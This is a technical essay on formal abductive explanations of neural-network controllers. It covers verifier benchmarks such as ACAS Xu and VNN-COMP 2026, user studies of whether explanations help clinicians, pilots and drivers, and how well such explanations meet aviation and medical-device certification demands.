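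The explanation for the braking controller's decision depends on the range of inputs considered. Suppose the manufacturer can prove that the sensor never gets warmer than 0.45. With closeness held at 0.9, the lowest possible score is then 0.4 − 0.045 − 0.35 = 0.005, so closeness alone guarantees braking. The only abductive explanation is now {a}, and temperature is irrelevant. Both this explanation and the original pair are correct for their respective ranges of inputs. If the cooling later failed and the sensor reached 0.6, the shorter explanation would no longer hold.

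For a controller with a few numerical inputs, engineers can often write down such limits, and Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 paper lists several methods that add them to the definition or extract them from data. For camera images, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a possible road scene, for the same reason nobody can fully specify what a runway looks like. The ε bound is a crude substitute. It keeps the images close to a real one, but it allows faint static that no camera would produce and excludes ordinary changes, such as a shadow that darkens a thousand pixels by half.

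Another response is to relax the guarantee. In the probabilistic version that Bassan, Huang and Katz describe, the output only has to stay the same with at least a chosen probability when the free features vary at random. If closing speed and temperature are equally likely to take any value, the car brakes about 94% of the time when closeness is held at 0.9, so {a} counts as an explanation at a 90% threshold. It is shorter than either of the strict explanations, but the temperature fault lies entirely within the 6% of cases it doesn't cover. The result also depends on assumed input probabilities, which may be wrong for the rare situations that cause accidents.

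Relaxing the guarantee doesn't necessarily make the computation easier. Under a probabilistic guarantee, holding an extra feature fixed can make the output less certain, so the deletion algorithm can no longer rely on trying each feature only once. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that finding even a minimal explanation of one decision is then NP-hard for decision trees, which are among the easiest models to explain under the strict definition.

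## How large a controller can formal explanations handle?

Formal explanations are already practical for a controller with a handful of numerical inputs, but not for one that steers a car from camera images. The verifier's work depends on how many inputs may vary and how far, as well as on the number of weights. The deletion algorithm also needs one verifier call per input.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

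Researchers have long tested verifiers on 45 early networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time left before the conflict determine which of the 45 networks runs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

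Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks in 2017. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to networks with ReLUs. It splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

The 2026 competition used the same ten properties. It tested four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all 186, proving that the property holds in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

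With five inputs, an engineer needs five verifier calls to find one minimal explanation of an advisory, and at most 32 to find them all. If each call took the full 116 seconds, 32 calls would take about an hour. But none of these explanations could include the previous advisory, because it selects the network and isn't one of its inputs. To find out whether it mattered, the engineer would have to run the same encounter through the four networks for the other previous advisories.

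### What verifiers can do now

Most of the leading tools use bound propagation, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could take. A ReLU that is certain to be on or off needs no approximation. But if a ReLU's input could lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the verifier replaces the function with straight lines above and below it. The upper line runs from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of up to 0.75, though the true output is 0.

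These errors accumulate through the layers. If the final ranges still rule out a different decision, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, for example into one case where a ReLU is on and another where it is off, and tries again on each part. Narrow input ranges are much easier to check because they leave fewer ReLUs undecided.

The competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four of the benchmarks.

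| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins Aerospace networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Networks that generate a picture of a car ahead and estimate its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

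Some of the picture-generating networks are far larger than the CIFAR-100 classifiers, yet α,β-CROWN solved a greater share of their problems, probably because only five input values vary. The benchmark's designers had also removed the easiest CIFAR-100 problems. Parameter count can also be misleading for VGG-16, the competition's largest network. It has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one or a few of its 150,528 input values to change.

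A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck gave none. A long-term goal of the competition is for tools to output proofs that other software could check. Until they do, a cautious certifier could ask for the same result from two independent verifiers.

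### Explaining images with VeriX

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits, traffic signs and TaxiNet, the set of taxiway pictures from the previous section. A camera on an aircraft's right wing took the TaxiNet pictures. The TaxiNet network has only 30 ReLUs, and its estimates of the distance to the centreline are off by 0.8 metres on average.

The average explanation for the digits contained 181 of 784 pixels and took about three minutes to compute, with ε at 5%. The average explanation for the traffic signs contained 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes, with ε at only 0.5%. Wu and colleagues also compared three kinds of network on all three tasks, with ε at 3%. The table gives the average minutes per image.

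| Network | Digits | Taxiway | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Two hidden layers of 30 neurons | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| Small convolutional network | 83 | 147 | 216 |

These times are short enough for an accident investigation or for a certifier examining a few dozen images, but too long for explaining an output to a pilot while the aircraft is moving.

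Anchors, a heuristic method that picks out image segments that seem to determine the output, took 13 seconds per digit and 26 seconds per traffic sign. Wu and colleagues tested its explanations by keeping the chosen segments and replacing the rest of the image with parts of other images. Over 1,000 replacements per image, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations held every time. This test is harsher than VeriX's guarantee, which covers only changes of up to ε, but it shows that the segments Anchors picks are often not enough to determine the output.

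*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor that produces smaller explanations in less time. In principle, an engineer can also make fewer verifier calls by freeing a whole block of pixels at once. If the verifier confirms that the output cannot change, that one call replaces dozens. Otherwise, the engineer can divide the block and try each half.

### Explaining a sequence of decisions

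A controller makes decisions repeatedly, and each one affects the inputs to the next. To explain why a robot took a certain route, an engineer needs a set of inputs, spread over several steps, that guarantees the whole sequence of actions.

Explaining each step separately and combining the results gives a correct explanation, but it can be much longer than necessary. Suppose the braking controller from the previous section runs again a tenth of a second later, when closeness has risen from 0.9 to 0.92. Closeness and sensor temperature explain the braking at each step, which makes four inputs in total. But if the temperature can't change in a tenth of a second, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, so three inputs are enough.

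Contrastive explanations of individual steps can't simply be combined either. Taken alone, the second step might seem to depend on a temperature change that the first step has already ruled out.

An engineer can avoid these errors by joining a copy of the network for each step into one large network and explaining that. But ten steps then require a network ten times as large, and verification time can grow exponentially with size. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* describes a cheaper method, which starts with every input at every step held fixed:

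1. Free as many inputs as possible at the first step. Since all later inputs are fixed, no later action can change unless the first one does, so the verifier needs to check only the first action.
2. Keep the inputs that the first step still needs, and do the same for the second. The first action is already guaranteed, so the verifier again needs only one copy of the network, plus the rules for how one step leads to the next.
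3. Continue in the same way to the last step.

This gives a minimal explanation, but not necessarily the smallest one. To find the smallest, the method works backwards. It searches for changes that would alter the action at one step, and uses the verifier to check whether the earlier steps allow them. Once it has found all the contrastive explanations, it computes their smallest hitting set.

They tested the methods on GridWorld, in which a simulated agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid, and on TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The GridWorld networks have eight inputs and two layers of eight neurons, and the TurtleBot networks have nine inputs and two layers of 32. The averages in the table cover only runs that finished within the three-hour limit for each step.

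| Method | GridWorld | TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|
| One large network | 304 s, 33 inputs, 98% finished | 1,084 s, 6 inputs, 91% finished |
| Each step separately | 1 s, 34 inputs, 99.9% finished | 1 s, 24 inputs, 100% finished |
| Steps in order | 1 s, 18 inputs, 99.7% finished | 764 s, 6 inputs, 97% finished |
| Working backwards to the smallest explanation | 39 s, 7 inputs, 99.7% finished | 267 s, 5 inputs, 97% finished |

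In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 inputs were enough to guarantee the entire route, an explanation short enough for an investigator to use. The five inputs consisted of part of the agent's starting location and a single obstacle sensor at the sixth step.

The method depends on exact rules for how the world changes between steps. When the TurtleBot turns by 30 degrees, each distance reading moves to the neighbouring sensor, and that rule is easy to write down. The researchers kept the rules simple by choosing runs in which every step, except perhaps the last, was a turn. For an insulin controller, the rules would have to describe how a dose affects later glucose readings, and the guarantee would hold only to the extent that the wearer's body followed them. For a car, they would have to describe how each camera image leads to the next.

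The sequences were also short, with at most 14 steps. If the driving network that braked for three seconds near a bridge planned a path ten times a second, an explanation of the whole event would have to cover 30 decisions.

### What engineers give up for speed

Researchers have several ways to explain larger networks, and each weakens a different part of the result.

| Method | What it saves | What it gives up |
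|---|---|---|
| Approximate verifier | The exhaustive search for a counterexample | Minimality: the explanation may include unnecessary inputs |
| Abstraction and refinement | Exact analysis of the easy checks | Nothing if the tool continues to the exact stage, otherwise minimality |
| Smaller ε | Many of the undecided ReLUs | Any guarantee for inputs further from the actual one |
| Probabilistic guarantee | The need to rule out every exception | Certainty: rare exceptions may remain |
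| Training the network to name sufficient inputs | The search for an explanation | The proof, unless a verifier confirms the named inputs |
| Explaining in terms of a few learned factors | Most of the verifier calls | Any guarantee for images that the factors can't represent |

An approximate verifier is the safest of these for certification, because its explanations are still true. Wu and colleagues used one on a traffic sign network with 106,416 ReLUs, and each explanation took about two and a half hours. On the small digit network, where they could compare it with an exact verifier, its explanations averaged 331 pixels instead of 181 and took about 60% as long to produce. On the small traffic sign network it saved no time.

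Abstraction means replacing the network with a simpler description that covers everything it could output. If the description shows that no allowed input changes the decision, the same is true of the network. If the description is too loose to show this, the tool refines it. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tries two approximations before exact analysis. For larger networks and inputs, NNV can also use conformal prediction, which estimates from samples how far the outputs are likely to vary but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

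### The distance to a driving network

The largest network that Wu and colleagues explained with an exact verifier has 60 ReLUs and about 93,000 weights. With an approximate verifier, they explained one with 106,416 ReLUs. Both results date from 2022, and today's verifiers could probably handle larger networks. For example, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems within 100 seconds each, on networks with millions of parameters. Explaining one 32-by-32 image takes 1,024 such checks, or at most about 28 hours with a 100-second limit on each, though the explanation might not be minimal because some checks would run out of time.

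The driving model AutoE2E has 80 million parameters, nearly 900 times as many as the largest network that VeriX explained exactly. The difference in the number of inputs is even larger. Suppose a car has eight cameras, as Tesla's system does, and each produces one million pixels. Explaining a single moment pixel by pixel would take eight million checks. At 2.6 seconds each, the average for the convolutional TaxiNet network, these would take about eight months. Each check on a real driving network would also be far harder.

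Modern vision systems often use transformers, which are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of two transformers that classify images. α,β-CROWN's developers made them small enough to verify, with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The competition's object detector is a cut-down version of the well-known YOLOv2 and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

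### What a set of pixels means

Even with faster verifiers, the explanations would still be hard to interpret. VeriX's explanation of a handwritten "2" includes parts of the digit and scattered pixels from the black background. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs these background pixels to rule out other digits, since white pixels in certain places would make the "2" look like a "0" or a "3". VeriX's counterexamples help by showing which digit the network would predict if a given pixel changed along with the free ones.

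The taxiway explanations trace the painted lines but also include an area at the bottom of the picture where there is sometimes no line. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network checks whether the centreline is present there. This interpretation is plausible, but it could be wrong even though the proof is correct. The verifier proved only that the estimate stays within the permitted error if the pixels in the explanation keep their values and the others change by at most ε.

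The size of an explanation also depends on the order in which VeriX tries to free the pixels. Wu and colleagues tried 100 random orders for each of ten digits, and the explanations varied in size.

Grouping the pixels makes an explanation shorter and faster to compute. If an engineer divides a taxiway picture into 54 blocks of 27 pixels, the deletion algorithm needs 54 calls instead of 1,458. The blocks are easier to read, but the engineer has to choose them well. Anchors also relies on dividing up the image, and in one traffic sign picture, strong background light led it to include an area outside the sign.

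A more promising approach is to replace the pixels with quantities that people already understand. One of the competition's benchmarks joins a taxiing controller to a second network that generates the camera picture. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. An engineer could use a verifier to check whether position and heading alone guarantee the steering command, which is close to what a certifier would want to know. But the proof would cover only pictures that the second network can generate, so if that network could not generate a wet taxiway, the explanation would not apply in the rain. The two numbers for the surroundings also have no agreed meaning, so someone would have to interpret them if they appeared in an explanation.

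## Do explanations help pilots, drivers and clinicians?

Regulators who want explanations for users assume that good explanations improve users' decisions. EASA expects pilots to judge from an explanation whether an output is appropriate, and the US exemption for decision-support software is based on the same assumption. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly in medicine. In most of those experiments, AI advice helped, but adding an explanation made little further difference.

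### Four outcomes that studies measure

An explanation can improve one of the outcomes below while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse. The examples involve a pilot using the collision network.

- **Understanding:** the pilot can say what an advisory depended on, or predict the advisory in a similar encounter.
- **Trust:** the pilot feels confident in the network and is willing to use it.
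- **Correct reliance:** the pilot follows advisories that are right and rejects those that are wrong.
- **Task performance:** the pilot's final decisions are better.

Trust is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask people about it, but it is a poor guide to the other three. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley scores that SHAP uses, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident, but no version made their decisions more accurate. Fraud detection is very different from flying, though both involve acting on a model's advice with limited time.

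Questionnaires can also miss a real benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations that users could act on improved their scores, but a survey alone would have suggested that empty explanations were just as good. A manufacturer that only asks pilots whether they like an explanation therefore learns little about whether it helps them.

### Clinicians and a biased model

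*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from bad AI advice. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged the likelihood of pneumonia and two other possible causes. Some of the advice came from a reasonably accurate model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

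Biased advice reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Heatmaps may help a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would recover less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps correctly showed this flaw by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Proof that the heatmaps were accurate would not have prevented those misdiagnoses.

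Other experiments have tested explanations of more ordinary advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the stage of a pregnancy from images. Two experiments gave dermatologists explanations resembling a dermatologist's own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found no gain in accuracy from the explanations, but the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a small one. The table shows average error for the sonographers and accuracy for the other groups.

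| Participants | No AI | AI advice | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, accurate model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 sonographers | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Dermatologists, earlier experiment | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant change |
| 76 dermatologists, later experiment | Not compared | 79.9% | 82.7% |

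Where the advice was sound, most of the improvement came from the advice itself. The extra gain from explanations was statistically significant only in the later dermatology experiment, where the effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.29). In that experiment, 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of the sonographers also did worse.

These experiments may be too small to detect a modest but worthwhile benefit, such as two extra correct diagnoses in every hundred. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so there is little solid evidence for or against a benefit.

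*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gain. In the study, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

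Part of the second difference may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The difference remained in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But it was not significant when the researchers looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on reliance give little support to this. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time, with or without the step-by-step reasoning. A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. When its first suggestion and the justification for it were both wrong, radiologists followed that suggestion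 80% of the time. Task performance improved in this trial, but there is no clear sign that radiologists became better at judging when to follow the model.

Even experts can rely far too much on wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Explanations would have to counteract an effect this large to be an effective safeguard.

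Explanations sometimes help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study in which clinicians given explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that users find highly reassuring. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations in diabetes self-management. Neither kind helped participants recognise wrong advice. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of someone who wears an insulin controller.

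### Air traffic controllers who disagree with the advice

In aviation, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested explanations on 34 working air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). The work was part of MAHALO, a project in SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme. The controllers first solved simulated conflicts between two aircraft by themselves. Weeks later, they received advice on similar conflicts. Some advice imitated the controller's own habits, some came from a neural network trained on the group's solutions, and some came from a system that optimised the route regardless of anyone's preferences.

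Each type of advice came at three levels of explanation. At the lowest, the controller saw only a line showing the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest also added text explaining the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest.

The researchers expected air traffic controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation. They found no significant overall effect on acceptance, agreement, self-rated understanding, workload or response time, and the trend was slightly negative. The controllers' own preferences seem to explain some of this. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual safety margin was close to the optimised one typically did not change the planned distance, while those who usually kept a different margin changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical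 miles.

A lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily a failure, because controllers learned from the explanation what the system was aiming for, and some of them disagreed with that aim. But the experiment can't show whether explanations improve correct reliance, because the advice was a matter of preference and the researchers planted no errors for the controllers to find.

In a more recent study, air traffic controllers did find faults in software agents. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. Both agents displayed which other aircraft they were taking into account. From this, the controllers worked out that the simpler agent, Hawk, was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another that was only 12 knots slower. The other agent,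 Falcon, also displayed its complete plan for each aircraft, which one participant described as "a lot to interpret".

This is good evidence of understanding, since the controllers could name a specific mistake. But no comparison group watched the agents without the displays, and experienced controllers might have noticed the mistake anyway. The agents also use rules and optimisation, so their designers know which aircraft they consider. For a neural network, someone would first have to establish that the displayed aircraft were the ones that influenced its decision.

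A test for pilots could follow the design in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024). Participants decide whether to carry out a landing trajectory that an AI system has also assessed, and the system fails in a predictable way. The researchers can then check whether participants notice bad advice and whether they work out when the system gives it.

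### How much can a person read in five seconds?

The participants in these experiments generally had time to look at the explanation, but drivers and pilots often do not. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the car asked the driver to take control seven seconds before it would reach a collision ahead.

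Suppose this happens at 110 km/h, when the car is about 214 metres from the crash. With hard braking, at 8 m/s², the car needs 58 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.9 seconds at its current speed. A driver who relies on the brakes must therefore press the pedal within about 5.1 seconds. If it takes three seconds to look up, find the hazard and move a foot into position, about two seconds remain.

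Adults typically read about four words a second, so a driver with two seconds could read eight words but would have no time left to consider whether they were true. "Crash ahead, lane blocked" would fit, but it describes the road rather than the network's reasons for handing over. The step-by-step explanations that Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists averaged 189 words, which would take the driver 47 seconds to read while the car travelled 1.4 kilometres.

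Automatic emergency braking also gives the driver little time to use an explanation. If the car brakes at the last moment that can still prevent a collision, it stops 3.8 seconds later. In that time, the driver would have to notice the braking, read the explanation, judge it and override the brakes. Overriding the brakes after one second would probably cause the collision, regardless of the explanation.

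Pilots also have little time to read an explanation when avoiding a collision. Designers of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, assume that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds of an advisory. In that time, a pilot who did nothing else could read 20 words. A suggested cruising altitude is less urgent, so it could come with a paragraph of reasons.

Designers can reduce the time pilots spend reading explanations by using pictures or sounds. A pilot can take in a symbol for the other aircraft at a glance, and could learn to recognise a few standard reasons as quickly as a warning tone. But the pilot still needs time to compare the stated reason with the situation outside. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that the MAHALO controllers were reluctant to base decisions on the system's outputs without inspecting them first.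 A person who can't inspect the output in time has to either trust it or ignore it, and a brief, reassuring reason might encourage them to trust it.

For these situations, the useful explanations come before or after the event. In training, a pilot can study dozens of encounters at leisure, including some where the network's advice is wrong, and learn when to doubt it. In flight, the pilot then only needs to recognise the situation.

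After the event, investigators have time for long explanations. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay a software agent's decisions step by step, from the conflict it detected to the strategy it chose. The agent has these steps to record because it picks strategies from a ranked list, whereas a network that maps numerical inputs directly to an output such as "strong left" has no such steps.

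Some evidence from cars suggests that explanations can help at this stage. According to *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), Omeiza and colleagues compared explanations of an automated car's actions with contrastive explanations, which also address why the car did not do something else. People who saw the contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

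### Experiments with formal explanations

No published experiment appears to have tested whether abductive explanations of a neural network help people make better decisions. A few experiments have tested related kinds of formal reasoning.

In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested something close to using explanations for training. They taught 99 adults to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind of organism, participants studied two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without help. The explanations came from a logic program, so they were exact accounts of how it reached its answers. One group saw the full chain of reasoning. Other groups saw versions in which the researchers merged details that led to the same conclusion (such as "water or mud"), removed details that did not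 distinguish the examples, or did both.

Merging details in the explanation made participants significantly more accurate than showing them the full version. Both merging and removing details also made them faster. Removing details alone did not significantly improve accuracy, and no version significantly changed participants' confidence. This matters for abductive explanations because the usual algorithm only removes features. A reader might gain more from an explanation that groups a hundred pixels into "the centreline" than from one that leaves out another fifty. The evidence is fairly weak, since one group had only 15 members and the overall effect on accuracy barely reached significance. Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment did not test whether having one is better than having none.

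People can also misread exact statements. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formal rules for a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag and asked whether the rules guaranteed a win. Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to accept the rules as valid, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods were more accurate but particularly prone to overconfidence.

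These rules specified behaviour rather than explaining an output, but readers of a formal explanation must also understand a guarantee correctly. Someone who sees that closeness and closing speed guarantee braking could easily conclude that nothing else ever affects it. That would be false for the braking controller in the earlier example, because sensor temperature matters when the closing speed is low.

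Larger studies don't necessarily fill the gap. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists one that showed "logic-style" explanations to 1,324 people and measured trust, confidence, preference and perceived accuracy, all of which are opinions. Formal explanations may also become too large to comprehend when a model has many variables, as *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges.

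Researchers could run a more direct test cheaply. They could give one group of engineers both abductive explanations of the braking controller's decision, a second group the SHAP scores for that decision, and a third group only the controller's inputs and outputs, then count how many engineers in each group find the temperature fault.

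## Do formal explanations meet the regulators' demands?

Formal explanations serve engineers and accident investigators fairly well when a controller has only a few inputs. They are much less useful to drivers, pilots and people who wear medical devices. The table combines the main demands from the three sectors and shows how well formal explanations meet each one, assuming a verifier can handle the network.

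| Demand | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unintended behaviour | Partly met | An explanation can expose a dependence that nobody suspected, but only for outputs that someone chose to explain |
| Strengthening the input-output link | Met, one output at a time | The proof establishes which inputs guarantee an output, but describing the whole network would take many explanations |
| Validity | Met | A verifier can prove or refute the claim that certain inputs guarantee the output |
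| Clarity and relevance to a user | Not met | A list of inputs doesn't help a user judge whether the output is appropriate |
| Timing | Partly met | Engineers can compute explanations before or after use, but seldom fast enough during it |
| Confidence | Not met | The proof gives no probability that the output is right |
| Accident reconstruction | Partly met | It works if the recorder saved every input and the manufacturer kept the exact network |
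| Instructions for use | Not met | The product's purpose, limits and performance have to come from other evidence |

Formal explanations are most useful for establishing validity, because EASA suggests no way to comply with EXP-17 and the FDA's draft guidance doesn't specify a test. But a valid explanation can still leave out something important, such as the sensor temperature in the braking example. A certifier who wants to know everything that could have affected an output has to ask for all the explanations of that output, or for a proof that the missing inputs are irrelevant. EASA could settle this by stating which of these EXP-17 requires.

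The closest thing to a measure of confidence is what Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius, the distance from the actual input to the nearest one that would change the decision. In the braking example, it is about 0.28 if every input can move by the same amount. A wrong decision can also have a large radius, so the radius doesn't show whether the decision is correct.

Investigators probably gain more from formal explanations than anyone else outside the manufacturer. They have time to compute an explanation, and because it holds for a whole region of inputs, they can also learn something about which other situations would have produced the same output. They still depend on what the recorder saved, and the log the EU requires for driverless vehicles doesn't include camera images.

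### What an engineer and a driver learn from the braking controller

Suppose an engineer computes both explanations of the decision to brake. The one containing closeness and sensor temperature reveals that temperature can matter. If no requirement mentions temperature, the explanation has exposed an unintended behaviour, as EASA hopes explanations will under EXP-02. The engineer can then use the verifier to check more generally whether a change in temperature alone can ever change the decision. It can, for about 4.5% of the possible combinations of closeness and closing speed. After retraining the controller, the engineer can repeat the check, and a negative result would prove that the dependence is gone.

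The driver learns almost nothing useful from either explanation on the dashboard. One is that an obstacle was close and the car was approaching it fast, which the driver can probably see. The other is that a temperature sensor was at 0.4, which is puzzling and gives the driver nothing to act on. Both explanations are correct, so the manufacturer can't use the proof to choose between them. A list of inputs also leaves out the goals and trade-offs that EASA suggests explaining to users.

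### What a proof about one output leaves open

The proof concerns the network's arithmetic, so it can't show whether the requirement was right. For example, when an obstacle is very close but the car isn't gaining on it, the car brakes if its sensor is cool but not if it's hot. At least one of these decisions must be wrong, but the proof doesn't show which. If the car is following a lorry at a steady distance, perhaps it shouldn't brake at all, and braking when the sensor is cool is the mistake.

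The proof also does not show whether the training data were representative. A network that learned to detect rulers in skin photographs could have a valid explanation consisting of the ruler's pixels. A dermatologist who saw it might spot the problem, but the proof would be equally sound whether the pixels belonged to the ruler or the melanoma. EASA deals with data in a separate objective, DM-08, under which the applicant confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD and represent it well enough.

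The sensor may also be wrong, and the proof assumes that its closeness reading of 0.9 is correct. If a plastic bag or a failing radar produced that reading, the car brakes unnecessarily, but the explanation is still valid.

Abductive explanations also don't cover the inputs between the ones explained. Each explanation holds its features at their exact values, and a small change in one of them can break the guarantee. With closeness at 0.9 and temperature at 0.4, the car brakes at any closing speed. With closeness at 0.89, the score at a closing speed of 0 is exactly 0, so the car doesn't brake. Engineers can use the verifier to check ranges instead. For example, the car always brakes when closeness is at least 0.9 and closing speed is at least 0.8, because raising either one never lowers the score. But even ranges taken from a thousand recorded decisions may leave most possible inputs uncovered.

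### Who has to trust the verifier?

Engineers, certifiers and investigators would rely on verifiers, though drivers need not know they exist. Even leading verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, as the 2026 competition showed. A false counterexample is easy to catch, because anyone can run the network on it and see whether the output changes. A false proof is more dangerous, because it would lead the deletion algorithm to drop an input that matters, and the resulting explanation would look no different from a correct one.

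In aviation, under DO-178C and its companion standard DO-330, the evidence an applicant needs about a software tool depends on the harm the tool could do. A verifier can't insert an error into the aircraft's software, but it can fail to detect one, so it would normally need the lightest of five levels of qualification. If the applicant used the verifier's proofs to justify skipping other checks on DAL A or B software, the verifier would need the next level up. For neural networks, EASA asks applicants to qualify the training environment when they claim credit for it, but has no specific objective for a verifier that produces explanations.

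Applicants can reduce the amount of software that others have to trust by having the verifier write out its proof. A much smaller program, which is easier to qualify, can then check each step. Applicants also have to run the verifier on the installed version of the controller, since rounding can invalidate an explanation.

Investigators are in a weaker position because the manufacturer holds the weights and may have chosen the verifier. They can repeat the proof with a second tool only if the manufacturer hands over the exact network.

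### The argument that explanation is optional

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still doubt that a certifier needs explanations at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Certification requires evidence that a system's behaviour stays within acceptable bounds.
2. An applicant can provide that evidence without explaining the network.
3. Explanation is therefore optional.

There is a good case for the first premise. US airworthiness rules concern what a system does, so an applicant can in principle meet them without explaining any output. If engineers could prove directly that ordinary software contained nothing unintended, they would also have much less need for trace links.

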